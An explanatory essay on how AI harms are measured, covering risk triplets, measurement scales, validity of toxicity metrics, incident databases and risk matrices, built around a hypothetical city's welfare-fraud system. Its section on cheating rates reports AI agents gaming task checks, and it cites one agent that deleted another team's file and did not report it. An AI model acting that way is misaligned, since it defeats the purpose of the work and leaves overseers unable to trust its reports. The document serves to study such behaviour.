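# Measuring AI Harms: Metrics, Qualitative Judgement and High-Stakes Decisions

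## Harm, risk, metrics and judgement

AI harm assessment is the practice of finding out what damage an AI system does or could do, to whom, and how severe it is. Companies do it before they release a product, public agencies before they buy one, and regulators and outside auditors when they check on either. Much of the work produces metrics, which are numbers that come from a stated procedure and represent some property of a system or its effects, such as the share of job applicants that a screening tool rejects. The rest is qualitative. Assessors interview people, read case files, argue about what the law requires, and then give a reasoned finding in words. They disagree about how much to rely on metrics, and the disagreement matters most when someone must decide whether to switch a system on or off.

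### A city looks for fraud

A hypothetical city receives 40,000 welfare applications a year and has the staff to investigate 2,000 of them. An AI system scores every application, and investigators review the 2,000 with the highest scores. The city withholds payment on those applications until an investigator closes the file.

Officials follow all this on a dashboard. Last year investigators confirmed fraud in 500 of the 2,000 selected cases and found none in the other 1,500. The median hold on payment lasted 31 days. The system selected 800 of the 10,000 applicants born abroad (8%) and 1,200 of the 30,000 born in the country (4%). Investigators confirmed fraud in 25% of the selected cases in each group. The figures refresh every night, so someone would notice within days if a software update doubled the number of selections.

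One of the 1,500 is Irene Dacosta, a home carer. Her employer pays a month in arrears, so the income she declares never matches the tax record for the same month. She explains this to an interviewer because nobody at the city had asked her about it. She had received a letter telling her she was suspected of fraud, with no reason given. The hold lasted seven weeks, during which she borrowed from her sister and then missed the rent. An investigator asked her neighbours who slept in her flat, and one of them still avoids her. That winter she did not claim a heating supplement she was entitled to, because she did not want another letter.

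The dashboard shows Irene as one of 1,500 cases, with a hold of 49 days. It doesn't show the neighbours. It also omits the heating supplement, since an unfiled claim leaves no record, and the city may even count it as a saving. But we can't tell from her account how many others are like her. She may be typical or the worst case of the year. The interview does reveal a cause, pay in arrears, so an analyst can now count how many of the 1,500 have employers who pay that way.

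Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, compare moving between qualitative and quantitative assessment to a visit to the doctor, who asks how the patient feels, orders a blood test, and then asks further questions based on the result. They say qualitative assessment is broader and can uncover problems that a fixed set of tests would miss, while quantitative assessment is narrower but can be standardised and used to compare systems.

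### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to the interests or rights of a person, a group or a society. The missed rent set back Irene's interests. Accusing her without giving reasons arguably infringed a right, and would have done so even if her money had come on time. Severity is how bad a harm is, and it depends on the harm's depth, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, or how often it happens. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its severity and likelihood.

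*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists possible victims ranging from individuals and communities to the environment and the planet. These include people who never use the system, such as Irene, who never used the investigators' fraud software.

A hazard is a source of danger, whether or not it hurts anybody. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it. Crossing in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing in an ocean liner is a small one because the liner is a safeguard. In the city, the hazard is a score that can put an honest person under investigation. If a high score stops payment automatically, the risk to the applicant is great. If a caseworker reads the file first and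 payments continue in the meantime, the same model poses a much smaller risk. An assessor who tests only the model therefore learns about the hazard but little about the risk. The paper adds that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, and that awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

### Risk as a set of triplets

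Agreement on the word "risk" has been hard to come by. In Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, there is an account of a committee that the Society for Risk Analysis set up to define it. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it. The definition that Kaplan and Garrick had offered in 1981 remains a common starting point. To ask about a risk, they hold, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of them:

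*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Suppose the city's engineers list three ways the system could wrongly cut off many households at once, and that at most one of them happens in any year.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Households cut off | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerical error freezes payments at one office | 0.20 | 100 | 0.245 |
| An update mis-scores everyone who recently moved | 0.04 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
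| A wrong setting holds payments across the city | 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.005 |

The last column gives the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against the number of households gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

Many engineers use a shorter definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequences, often in euros per year, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets beside the triplets. For the city, that comes to 20 + 40 + 50 = 110 households a year. Kaplan and Garrick find this definition misleading and prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence. No actual year in the city would match the figure of 110. In about three years out of four nothing on the list happens, and in one year out of two hundred 10,000 households go without money. A city that wrongly cut off exactly 110 households every year would get the same figure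 but need quite different preparations.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that neither a single number nor a single curve is enough to express risk, because the analyst is also unsure of the frequencies behind the curve. They draw a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. On the 90% curve, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency for 1,000 households is no higher than the one shown.

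Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that any such list of scenarios is incomplete and that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a residual category for everything not on the list. They argue that evidence can inform the probability of this category as it can any other, and that the absence of any such event so far is always available as evidence. That evidence is stronger when the record is longer, so it is fairly strong for many reactors that have run for many years and very weak for a fraud model that the city retrains every spring.

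The damage *x* can combine several kinds of consequence. Kaplan's example is a fire whose consequences, listed side by side, are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. So the definition can include what Irene described, even though its title contains the word "quantitative". To draw a curve, though, an analyst must rank the damages, at least within each kind. A harm that is only described can go in the table, but it can't go on the curve until somebody ranks it against others. That may be impossible where values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale.

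### Four scales

How much arithmetic a finding can bear depends on its scale of measurement. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four in 1946.

A *nominal* scale sorts things into kinds. The city might code the reason for each selection as 1 for income, 2 for address and 3 for household size, but the average of those codes would be meaningless. An *ordinal* scale adds an order, such as low, medium and high severity, but does not fix the distance between grades. An *interval* scale has meaningful distances but an arbitrary zero. For example, 1 March and 31 March are 30 days apart, but no calendar date is twice another. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so a 60-day hold is twice as long as a 30-day hold. Money, counts of people and probabilities are also measured on ratio scales.

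Quantitative assessment needs an interval or ratio scale. Semi-quantitative assessment, which sorts risks into ordered grades, is ordinal even when the grades are numbered. Qualitative assessment may produce a nominal label ("unlawful disclosure") or a finding that isn't measured on any scale, such as an explanation of why Irene stopped applying.

Ratio arithmetic on ordinal grades can give misleading results. A common form of risk matrix grades likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Risk A, with likelihood 3 and severity 3, scores 9 and outranks risk B, with likelihood 2 and severity 4, which scores 8. But the severity grades only show order, so they could as well be labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With those labels A scores 12 and B scores 16, so the ranking flips although neither risk has changed. Similarly, unless someone has checked the fraud scores against outcomes, an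 application that scores 80 can't be assumed to be twice as likely to be fraudulent as one that scores 40.

### Subjective numbers and objective findings

Whether a finding is a number is a separate question from whether it depends on who is judging. Some numerical findings depend on the judge and some do not, and the same is true of non-numerical findings. In ordinary speech, people treat "quantitative" and "objective" as the same idea, and Piorkowski and colleagues include the word "objective" in their definition of quantitative assessment.

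| | Anyone with the records can check it | It rests on the assessor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Investigators closed 1,500 of 2,000 files without finding fraud | An engineer gives a 4% probability that the next update will mis-score people who moved |
| **Words** | A hospital's AI system disclosed a patient's record to a stranger | A reviewer finds the letter to Irene degrading |

Kaplan and Garrick give the two kinds of number different names. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. A *probability* measures a state of knowledge. To give probabilities a shared meaning, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An engineer who puts the probability of the bad update at 4% is as confident of it as of drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 40 or lower. This comparison makes the estimate's meaning clear but doesn't show whether the estimate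 is right.

Kaplan dislikes the word "subjective" even here. He argues that a probability, properly used, is determined by the evidence through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. He cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the claim that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must reach the same figure. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but two engineers in a city office never share all their background knowledge. One may sincerely say 4% and the other 15%, and the figures alone don't show which of them has better grounds.

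The access log proves that the patient's record was disclosed, so this finding is firmer than either estimate and needs no percentage. Deciding how grave the disclosure was does take judgement. The count of 1,500 also depends partly on judgement, because investigators had to decide what to classify as fraud. Whether "no fraud found" is good evidence that an applicant was honest is a question of validity, the degree to which a metric supports the conclusions people draw from it.

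### What the NIST framework asks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, explicitly covers harms that lack metrics. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods. It recommends that organisations start with the most significant risks and properly document those they will not or cannot measure. Where metrics do not yet exist, organisations should consider other ways to track the risk. They should also let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and use this feedback in their metrics. Assessors who did not build the system should take part.

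The companion playbook, NIST's *Measure*, suggests that organisations justify each decision not to measure and record the metrics they considered but did not use. The second record reveals more, because it lets a reader see whether the city dropped a metric that would have embarrassed it. For Irene's heating supplement, the city's entry might read: "We did not measure deterred claims, because people who do not apply leave no record. We will interview 30 former applicants each spring." Without such an entry, officials can easily mistake a blank on the dashboard for a zero. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either low or high.

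The framework gives less guidance on what should follow. NIST says development and deployment should stop when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. Piorkowski and colleagues found a similar gap in the AI rules and proposals of the time, which mostly prescribed processes and paperwork and set no values for any metric to reach. A city could therefore document every year that it does not measure deterred claims without ever doing anything about them.

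NIST is replacing the 2023 text. According to a notice added later to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the names of the four functions. Version 1.0 remains the finished text while the successor is a draft.

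### How far to quantify

Kaplan and Garrick favour quantifying risk wherever possible. When people say they have too little data to use probabilities, they reply that probability is precisely the tool for handling a lack of data. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin on draft guidance for technology risk, also recommends that organisations quantify such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against everything else. The practical case for this is that executives will divide the budget anyway, and harms without figures can easily lose out on funding to those that have them.

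On a more modest view, the number is one input among several. Kaplan and Garrick also hold this view. They argue that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits, and that the analysis is meant to inform the choice between options. Risk-informed regulation, familiar from nuclear safety, rests on the same idea.

Others would refuse to put numbers on some harms at all. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports Stirling's 2007 argument that risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. This objection concerns a lack of knowledge, so better evidence could in principle meet it. No amount of evidence would meet the objection that some values are incommensurable, because someone who knew everything about Irene's humiliation would still have no common scale for comparing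 it with recovered money.

Much of the disagreement with Stirling is about whether a number based on weak evidence is still presented with its uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves shows the uncertainty, because the curves are further apart when it is greater. A dashboard cell has room for only one figure. If the city surveyed former applicants and estimated 300 deterred claims a year, with a plausible range from 50 to 1,200, the mayor might well see only the 300. Describing the harm only in words avoids that mistake, but gives the mayor no idea whether Irene's case is one of 50 or one of 1,200.

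## What makes a measure of harm valid

A figure can have a correctly calculated range and still measure the wrong thing. If the city's survey of former applicants counted everyone who had stopped claiming, it would include people who stopped because they had found work. Interviewing ten times as many people would narrow the range but not correct this mistake.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that mistakes of this kind cause many of the harms that researchers attribute to unfair algorithms. An assessor can't directly observe a construct such as poverty or unfairness, so they observe something else and assume a link between the two. In one of their examples, which is close to what happened to Irene Dacosta, the UK's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported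 that someone who earned £1,000 a month, and received it on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 and lose benefits in May. The system recorded both payments correctly, but its designers had wrongly assumed that wages received within a month were always for one month's work.

### From a harm to a number

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its welfare website, and officials want to know how often it produces toxic replies. They have to make six decisions, each with more than one reasonable option.

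| Step | The city's choice | A choice that would give a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the construct | Replies that demean applicants | Replies that upset applicants |
| Define it | Replies that liken disabled, older or foreign-born people to animals, objects or diseases | The same, plus slurs |
| Choose a proxy | Replies that an automatic classifier flags | Replies that two trained readers both mark |
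| Collect data | 20,000 replies drawn at random from October | Replies to 2,000 prompts written to provoke insults |
| Compute | Flagged replies divided by all replies | Conversations with a flagged reply divided by all conversations |
| Interpret | "The chatbot rarely demeans applicants" | "The classifier flagged 1.4% of October's replies" |

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide this path into four levels. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to observable features, such as the comparisons with animals and diseases in the table. The third level is the instruments (classifiers, instructions for readers, scoring rules), and the fourth is the measurements. They want developers to settle the definition before building the instrument, because the people affected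 can help debate a definition. A disabled applicant can explain why it is demeaning to be called "inspirational", but would struggle to tell from a classifier's code that it misses this case.

Developers often do not define the harm they are measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, offer only a general description of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

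What a rate of harm measures depends on the data used to calculate it. October's replies can show what an ordinary applicant is likely to see. Prompts written to provoke insults help engineers find weaknesses, but a rate calculated from them would badly overstate how often applicants are insulted. Before launch, there are no real conversations to sample, and Wallach and colleagues note that old conversations from another chatbot are a poor substitute because what users type depends on what the system has just replied. Some developers simulate users instead, but they then have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

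Even the division in the fifth step can mislead. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 replies are demeaning, a true rate of 0.5%. The classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it flags 80 + 199 = 279 replies, or 1.4%, and seven in ten of them are harmless. If the engineers then halve the number of demeaning replies to 50, the classifier flags about 240 replies, or 1.2%. The metric has fallen by only a seventh although the harm has halved, so an official watching the dashboard might conclude that the repair had failed.

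The city can correct for this if readers check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies. With *s* for the share of demeaning replies that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In this example, the correction gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.005, the 0.5% we started with. It works only if the values of *s* and *f* are correct for the replies being measured, and they may change whenever the chatbot or its users do.

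### Testing the toxicity rate

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of an unchanged thing gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much. A conventional classifier gives the same reply the same label every time, so it automatically passes the simplest reliability test. When a language model does the labelling, the city has to check whether its labels are consistent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same measurement framework to language models used as judges, and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors largely cancel out over 20,000 replies. But a classifier that can't recognise insults in Somali makes a systematic error, which a reliability test won't detect because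 the classifier misses those insults every time.

Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects of it, starting with a "sniff test" of whether the results look plausible. Four of these aspects matter most for the toxicity rate.

A metric has *content validity* if it includes everything that matters in the construct and leaves out what doesn't. The city's definition omits slurs, which any applicant would expect it to include. Slurs are easy to add, but it is harder to decide whether a curt reply to a frightened person is demeaning, because people disagree about what "demeaning" means.

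*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The city could compare the classifier's labels with those of trained readers. Agreement with a second classifier would be weaker evidence if both learned from the same labelled examples, since they would make the same mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, despite the problem with the proxy. The comparison should also include things the metric ought not to track. A reply that correctly tells someone their claim has failed is bad news but not demeaning, so a classifier that flags it is partly measuring bad news.

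To have *predictive validity*, a metric has to predict something relevant that was not used to calculate it. If the toxicity rate rises in the same month as complaints about insults, that is some evidence of predictive validity. In a well-known failure, US hospitals used software that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Obermeyer and colleagues found that in one such model, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them. A model can predict costs accurately and still fail this test, because the hospitals wanted to know how much care patients needed.

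Another way to test the city's figure is to look at who receives the toxic replies. Wallach and colleagues suggest checking whether demeaning replies follow messages that mention the groups concerned. If 2% of the chatbot's replies go to people who have mentioned a disability, and those people receive half of the demeaning replies, then 12.5% of the replies they receive are demeaning, compared with 0.5% of all replies.

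*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the metric. If the city blocks every reply that the classifier flags, a disabled applicant who wants help describing the insults in a complaint may get no answer. Jacobs and Wallach hold that measurements should not be used where the consequences would compromise values we wish to uphold. The city is drawing two conclusions from its classifier, that demeaning replies are rare and that blocking flagged replies will protect people. The consequences bear on the second conclusion, even though misusing a measurement, such as a thermometer reading, does not make it less accurate.

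Few published measures examine how an AI system's output affects the person who receives it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 computing papers, nearly all from before 2024, and extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. About 57% assessed the model, 43% its outputs and 25% the interaction between users and outputs, with some measures covering more than one of these. All the measures of dignity assessed interaction. Most of this literature therefore measures hazards, such as demeaning replies, rather than the harm that can result when someone reads them. The papers also gave little guidance on what result should lead someone to change or withdraw a system.

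### Incident counts and severity ratings

Incident databases start from the other end, with reports of what went wrong in use. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from Negligible to Catastrophic. The reports are voluntary, and MIT warns that this biases the sample. What reaches the database is a product of three quantities:

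reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose a product has a million uses in its first year and causes 100 harms, of which users report 10%, or 10 harms. The next year it has four million uses and causes 200 harms, and after press coverage users report 20% of them, or 40. Reports have quadrupled and harms have doubled, but harms per use have halved. To tell these changes apart, an analyst needs the number of uses, which usually only the company knows, and an estimate of how many harms go unreported.

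The same difficulty affects the mix of incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files. The site labels them as reports, not verified events. A language model graded 3.4% of them severe and 40.7% negligible. The 3.4% figure doesn't measure how much of all agent misbehaviour is severe, because someone who loses a database has more reason to post about it than someone whose agent renamed a file.

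Some harms never become incidents. MIT says that its scale rates individual events and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many of them, such as worker displacement. The scale would also miss the heating supplement that Irene didn't claim. Better reporting would not fix this, so an analyst would have to look for such harms in population data, for example by comparing take-up of the supplement before and after the city introduced its fraud system.

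Little is documented about how closely people agree on the severity of the same incident. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently, because their information is incomplete and the facts are uncertain. MIT says that agreement between its language model and the experts' consensus is about as high as agreement between two independent experts. It has not yet published the figure, and the comparison is reassuring only if the two experts agree closely.

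When a figure for agreement between raters appears, a raw percentage won't be enough. MIT grades an incident Negligible for every kind of harm its report doesn't mention, so most grades in most categories are probably Negligible. Two raters who each chose Negligible at random nine times in ten would agree on at least 81% of incidents. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, which would make a raw agreement of 85% little better than guessing. It would also help to know why raters differ. A fuller report will settle the disagreement if one rater hadn't read that Irene missed her rent, but not if both know and one still calls the harm minor.

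### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. Such a record avoids some of these problems because the tester controls the denominator. One measure in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

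OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is somewhat uncertain whether it ranks below Gemini 4 Neon, but it clearly ranks below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan, an outside tester, gave all the models the same tasks and kept the test items private so that developers could not train on them. The results are therefore good evidence that some models cheat far more than others on these tasks. Gray Swan does sell private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

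Use in the world is another matter. A model can score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating once in 25 runs in all of them. To a firm whose agents spend all day clearing shared storage, the difference could be enormous. If *pⱼ* is the cheating rate in scenario *j*, and *wⱼ* is the share of a firm's work that resembles it, the firm's own rate would be:

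*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *w₂₅p₂₅*

The published average sets every *w* to 1/25, which probably matches no firm's mix of work. Gray Swan releases its results for each environment, so a buyer can at least reweight them.

Reweighting can't help with tasks that resemble none of the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what agents do. Even if they were, a model that cheated in none of them might still cheat in up to 11% of kinds of task, at 95% confidence (0.89^25 is about 0.05). A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may also not hold when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with some 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

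Other measures of cheating differ too widely to provide a good check. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists three estimates for hacking exercises: NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of passes. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. In Kouremetis's audit, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. The models and detection methods also differed. NIST presents its numbers as what its current tool detected, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise asks readers to treat its own cheating figures as lower bounds.

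Cheating is hard to detect because an agent's log is long and the cheat may be a single line. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports on a test that Meta built from 169 logs, which average 264 commands each, typically with one that is a cheat. The best language model at finding these commands scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat, so that software can reliably recognise when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable but somewhat reduces its content validity, because agents may also cheat in ways that nobody planted.

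*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) is a headline that makes a claim about predictive validity, that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse behaviour when more is. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, which makes the link plausible for cheating in general. Validating Gray Swan's score would mean checking whether, among the 20 models that have one, those with higher scores also cheat more often in real firms' logs.

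A low score also doesn't measure safety as a whole. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A cheating rate also doesn't measure severity, since the deleted file and a harmless shortcut each count as one cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has warned that the consequences could grow with models' abilities even if the cheating rate stays the same.

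### Multiplying grades

Renumbering the grades in a risk matrix can reverse its ranking, as it did for the two risks that scored 9 and 8. The matrix can also rank risks wrongly when everyone accepts the numbering, because each grade covers a range. Suppose each of the city's five likelihood grades spans 20 percentage points, and its severity grades cover up to 10 households, up to 100, up to 1,000, up to 10,000, and more than 10,000.

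| Risk | Probability in a year | Households cut off | Grades | Score | Probability × households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 110 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 72 |
| B | 35% | 9,000 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 3,150 |
| C | 41% | 101 | 3 × 3 | 9 | 41 |
| D | 59% | 999 | 3 × 3 | 9 | 589 |

Risk B would cut off 44 times as many households as risk A in an average year, yet the matrix ranks it last. Someone who distrusts averages, as Kaplan and Garrick do, may not accept that comparison. However, risk D is more likely than risk C and nearly ten times as severe. It is worse on any view, but the matrix gives both the same score.

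Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can even get every such comparison backwards. A simple matrix might score probability and damage from 0 to 1 and divide both scales at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both scales is "low", and a risk above 0.5 on only one is "medium". If more damaging risks are less likely, so that probability equals 0.75 minus damage, every medium risk has a smaller product of probability and damage than every low one. For example, a low risk with probability 0.45 and damage 0.30 has a product of 0.135, while a medium risk with probability 0.65 and damage 0.10 has a product of 0.065. AI harms may well follow such a pattern, with mild errors occurring every day and severe ones rarely.

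Cox proposed conditions for a sound risk matrix, including that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. A matrix can also get people from different departments to discuss the same list of risks. They don't need the multiplication for that, and if they know the probabilities and the numbers of households, they can write those down instead.

### Ranking without false arithmetic

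People can often order harms by severity but can't say how far apart they are. Vei and colleagues propose a framework for these cases, called AI Harmonics. Annotators grade the severity of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. The framework then calculates a score, AIH, for each type of harm, which reflects how its incidents are concentrated across the severity grades. AIH adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need attention most urgently.

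The framework has advantages over the risk matrix. Nobody has to invent a probability for each harm, and outsiders can do the grading. The ranking also remained stable when Vei and colleagues changed the order of severity and added noise to the annotations, which is evidence of reliability.

The evidence for validity is weaker. Vei and colleagues compare AIH with the Criticality Index, an older measure from cyber security, and treat a strong correlation between them as confirmation. But they also say that each is a linear transformation of the other on the same rankings. Two such measures must correlate perfectly, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so the comparison can't count as evidence of convergent validity. Inferring urgency from concentration also requires information that AIH leaves out, such as how many people each type of harm affects. The incidents also come from a public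 repository, so the data have the reporting problems of such sources.

Vei and colleagues describe the Criticality Index as an average of ranks, so it still relies on arithmetic that treats every step between grades as equal. For example, on a four-grade scale, suppose 60% of incidents of harm type X are grade 1 and 40% are grade 4, while 70% of incidents of type Y are grade 2 and 30% are grade 3. The average grade is 2.2 for X and 2.3 for Y, so Y looks worse. If the grades stood for damage of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the averages would be 3.8 and 2.6, and X would look much worse. If AIH is a linear transformation of such an average, it has the same weakness, though this will matter little where one type of harm is clearly more serious than another.

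Two types of harm can be compared using only the order of the grades. One type counts as worse only if, at every grade, at least as large a share of its incidents reach that grade or higher. This test can't rank X and Y, because all of Y's incidents reach grade 2, compared with 40% of X's, but 40% of X's reach grade 4 and none of Y's do. To rank them, someone has to decide how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm.

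## Why some harms resist measurement

No amount of data will reveal how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm. But people also call harms unmeasurable only because nobody ran the right survey in time. Four obstacles are easy to confuse. People may disagree about what the harm consists of. They may agree on that but have no common unit for weighing it against anything else. The harm may build up so slowly, or across so many people, that nobody notices it. Or it may have several possible causes that nobody can tell apart. Better data can usually expose slow harms and can sometimes isolate a cause, but people would still have to decide what dignity is and how much money would justify a false accusation.

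### Slow harms and uncertain causes

Suppose the city's caseworkers used to read every welfare file and now read only those with high fraud scores. After five years, some of them have become worse at recognizing when something unusual in a file, such as pay in arrears, is innocent. The decline is gradual and no single day stands out, so nobody files an incident report. The city could measure the loss of skill by giving caseworkers the same 50 old files every year, without the scores, and counting their mistakes. However, it has to run the first test before the system arrives. Otherwise, it can at best compare its staff with those of a city that never bought such a system.

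Public trust is harder to track because a year's change may be smaller than a survey's margin of error. Suppose half of all residents trust the city to treat them fairly, and that share falls by half a percentage point a year. If the city surveys 1,000 people each time, the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the fall would take about nine years to exceed it. The city can solve this problem by paying for larger surveys. With 10,000 people in each, the fall would exceed the margin of error in about three years.

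In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly. The probability of harm looks low for one post and high for a year of posts, so an assessor has to decide which event the probability refers to. Similarly, if each application to the city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a wrongful eviction, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful eviction among 40,000 applications is 1 − 0.9999^40,000, or 98%.

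Even when a harm is well measured, AI may not have caused it. Trust in the city might have fallen because of a recession or a corrupt mayor, and Irene Dacosta might have missed the rent anyway. To find out how often a hold on payment causes missed rent, the city could randomly choose half of the applicants it selects for investigation and keep paying them in the meantime. Suppose 30% of those on hold then miss the rent, compared with 12% of those still being paid. About 12% of the first group would have missed it anyway, so the hold caused at least 18 of every 30 cases of missed rent in that group. Irene's may be one of the other 12, so the experiment gives good evidence about the policy but can't show whether the hold caused her to miss the rent.

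Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on a harm that reaches everyone at once. Gasiola and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate whether a résumé-scoring tool harms society more broadly. If nearly every employer in a country uses the tool, researchers have no unaffected job market there to use as a comparison. They can compare the country with other countries, or with its own past before the tool spread, but those differ in many other ways too.

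### Disagreement about the harm itself

Suppose the city's chatbot offers an interpreter to anyone with a Somali name. The city asks 100 people whether this is demeaning, and 55 say yes. The margin of error is about 10 points, so officials can't be sure that most people find it demeaning. They then ask 10,000 people and again get 55%, with a margin of one point. The larger survey measures more precisely how divided people are, but it doesn't help officials determine whether the offer is demeaning.

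The larger survey can also show who disagrees. If 80% of Somali speakers object and only half of everyone else does, the city should act on that difference, but it still has to decide whose view counts for more, and why. It could publish the rate of demeaning replies under both definitions, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

Loss of dignity is also hard to measure because people can lose it without feeling distressed. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, discusses public bathrooms that people in wheelchairs can't use without someone's help. An assessor can count the bathrooms and ask users how embarrassed they feel, but someone who has needed help for twenty years may report no embarrassment. A questionnaire can't settle whether that person has lost dignity, because the answer depends on whether dignity is a feeling or a standing among other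 people.

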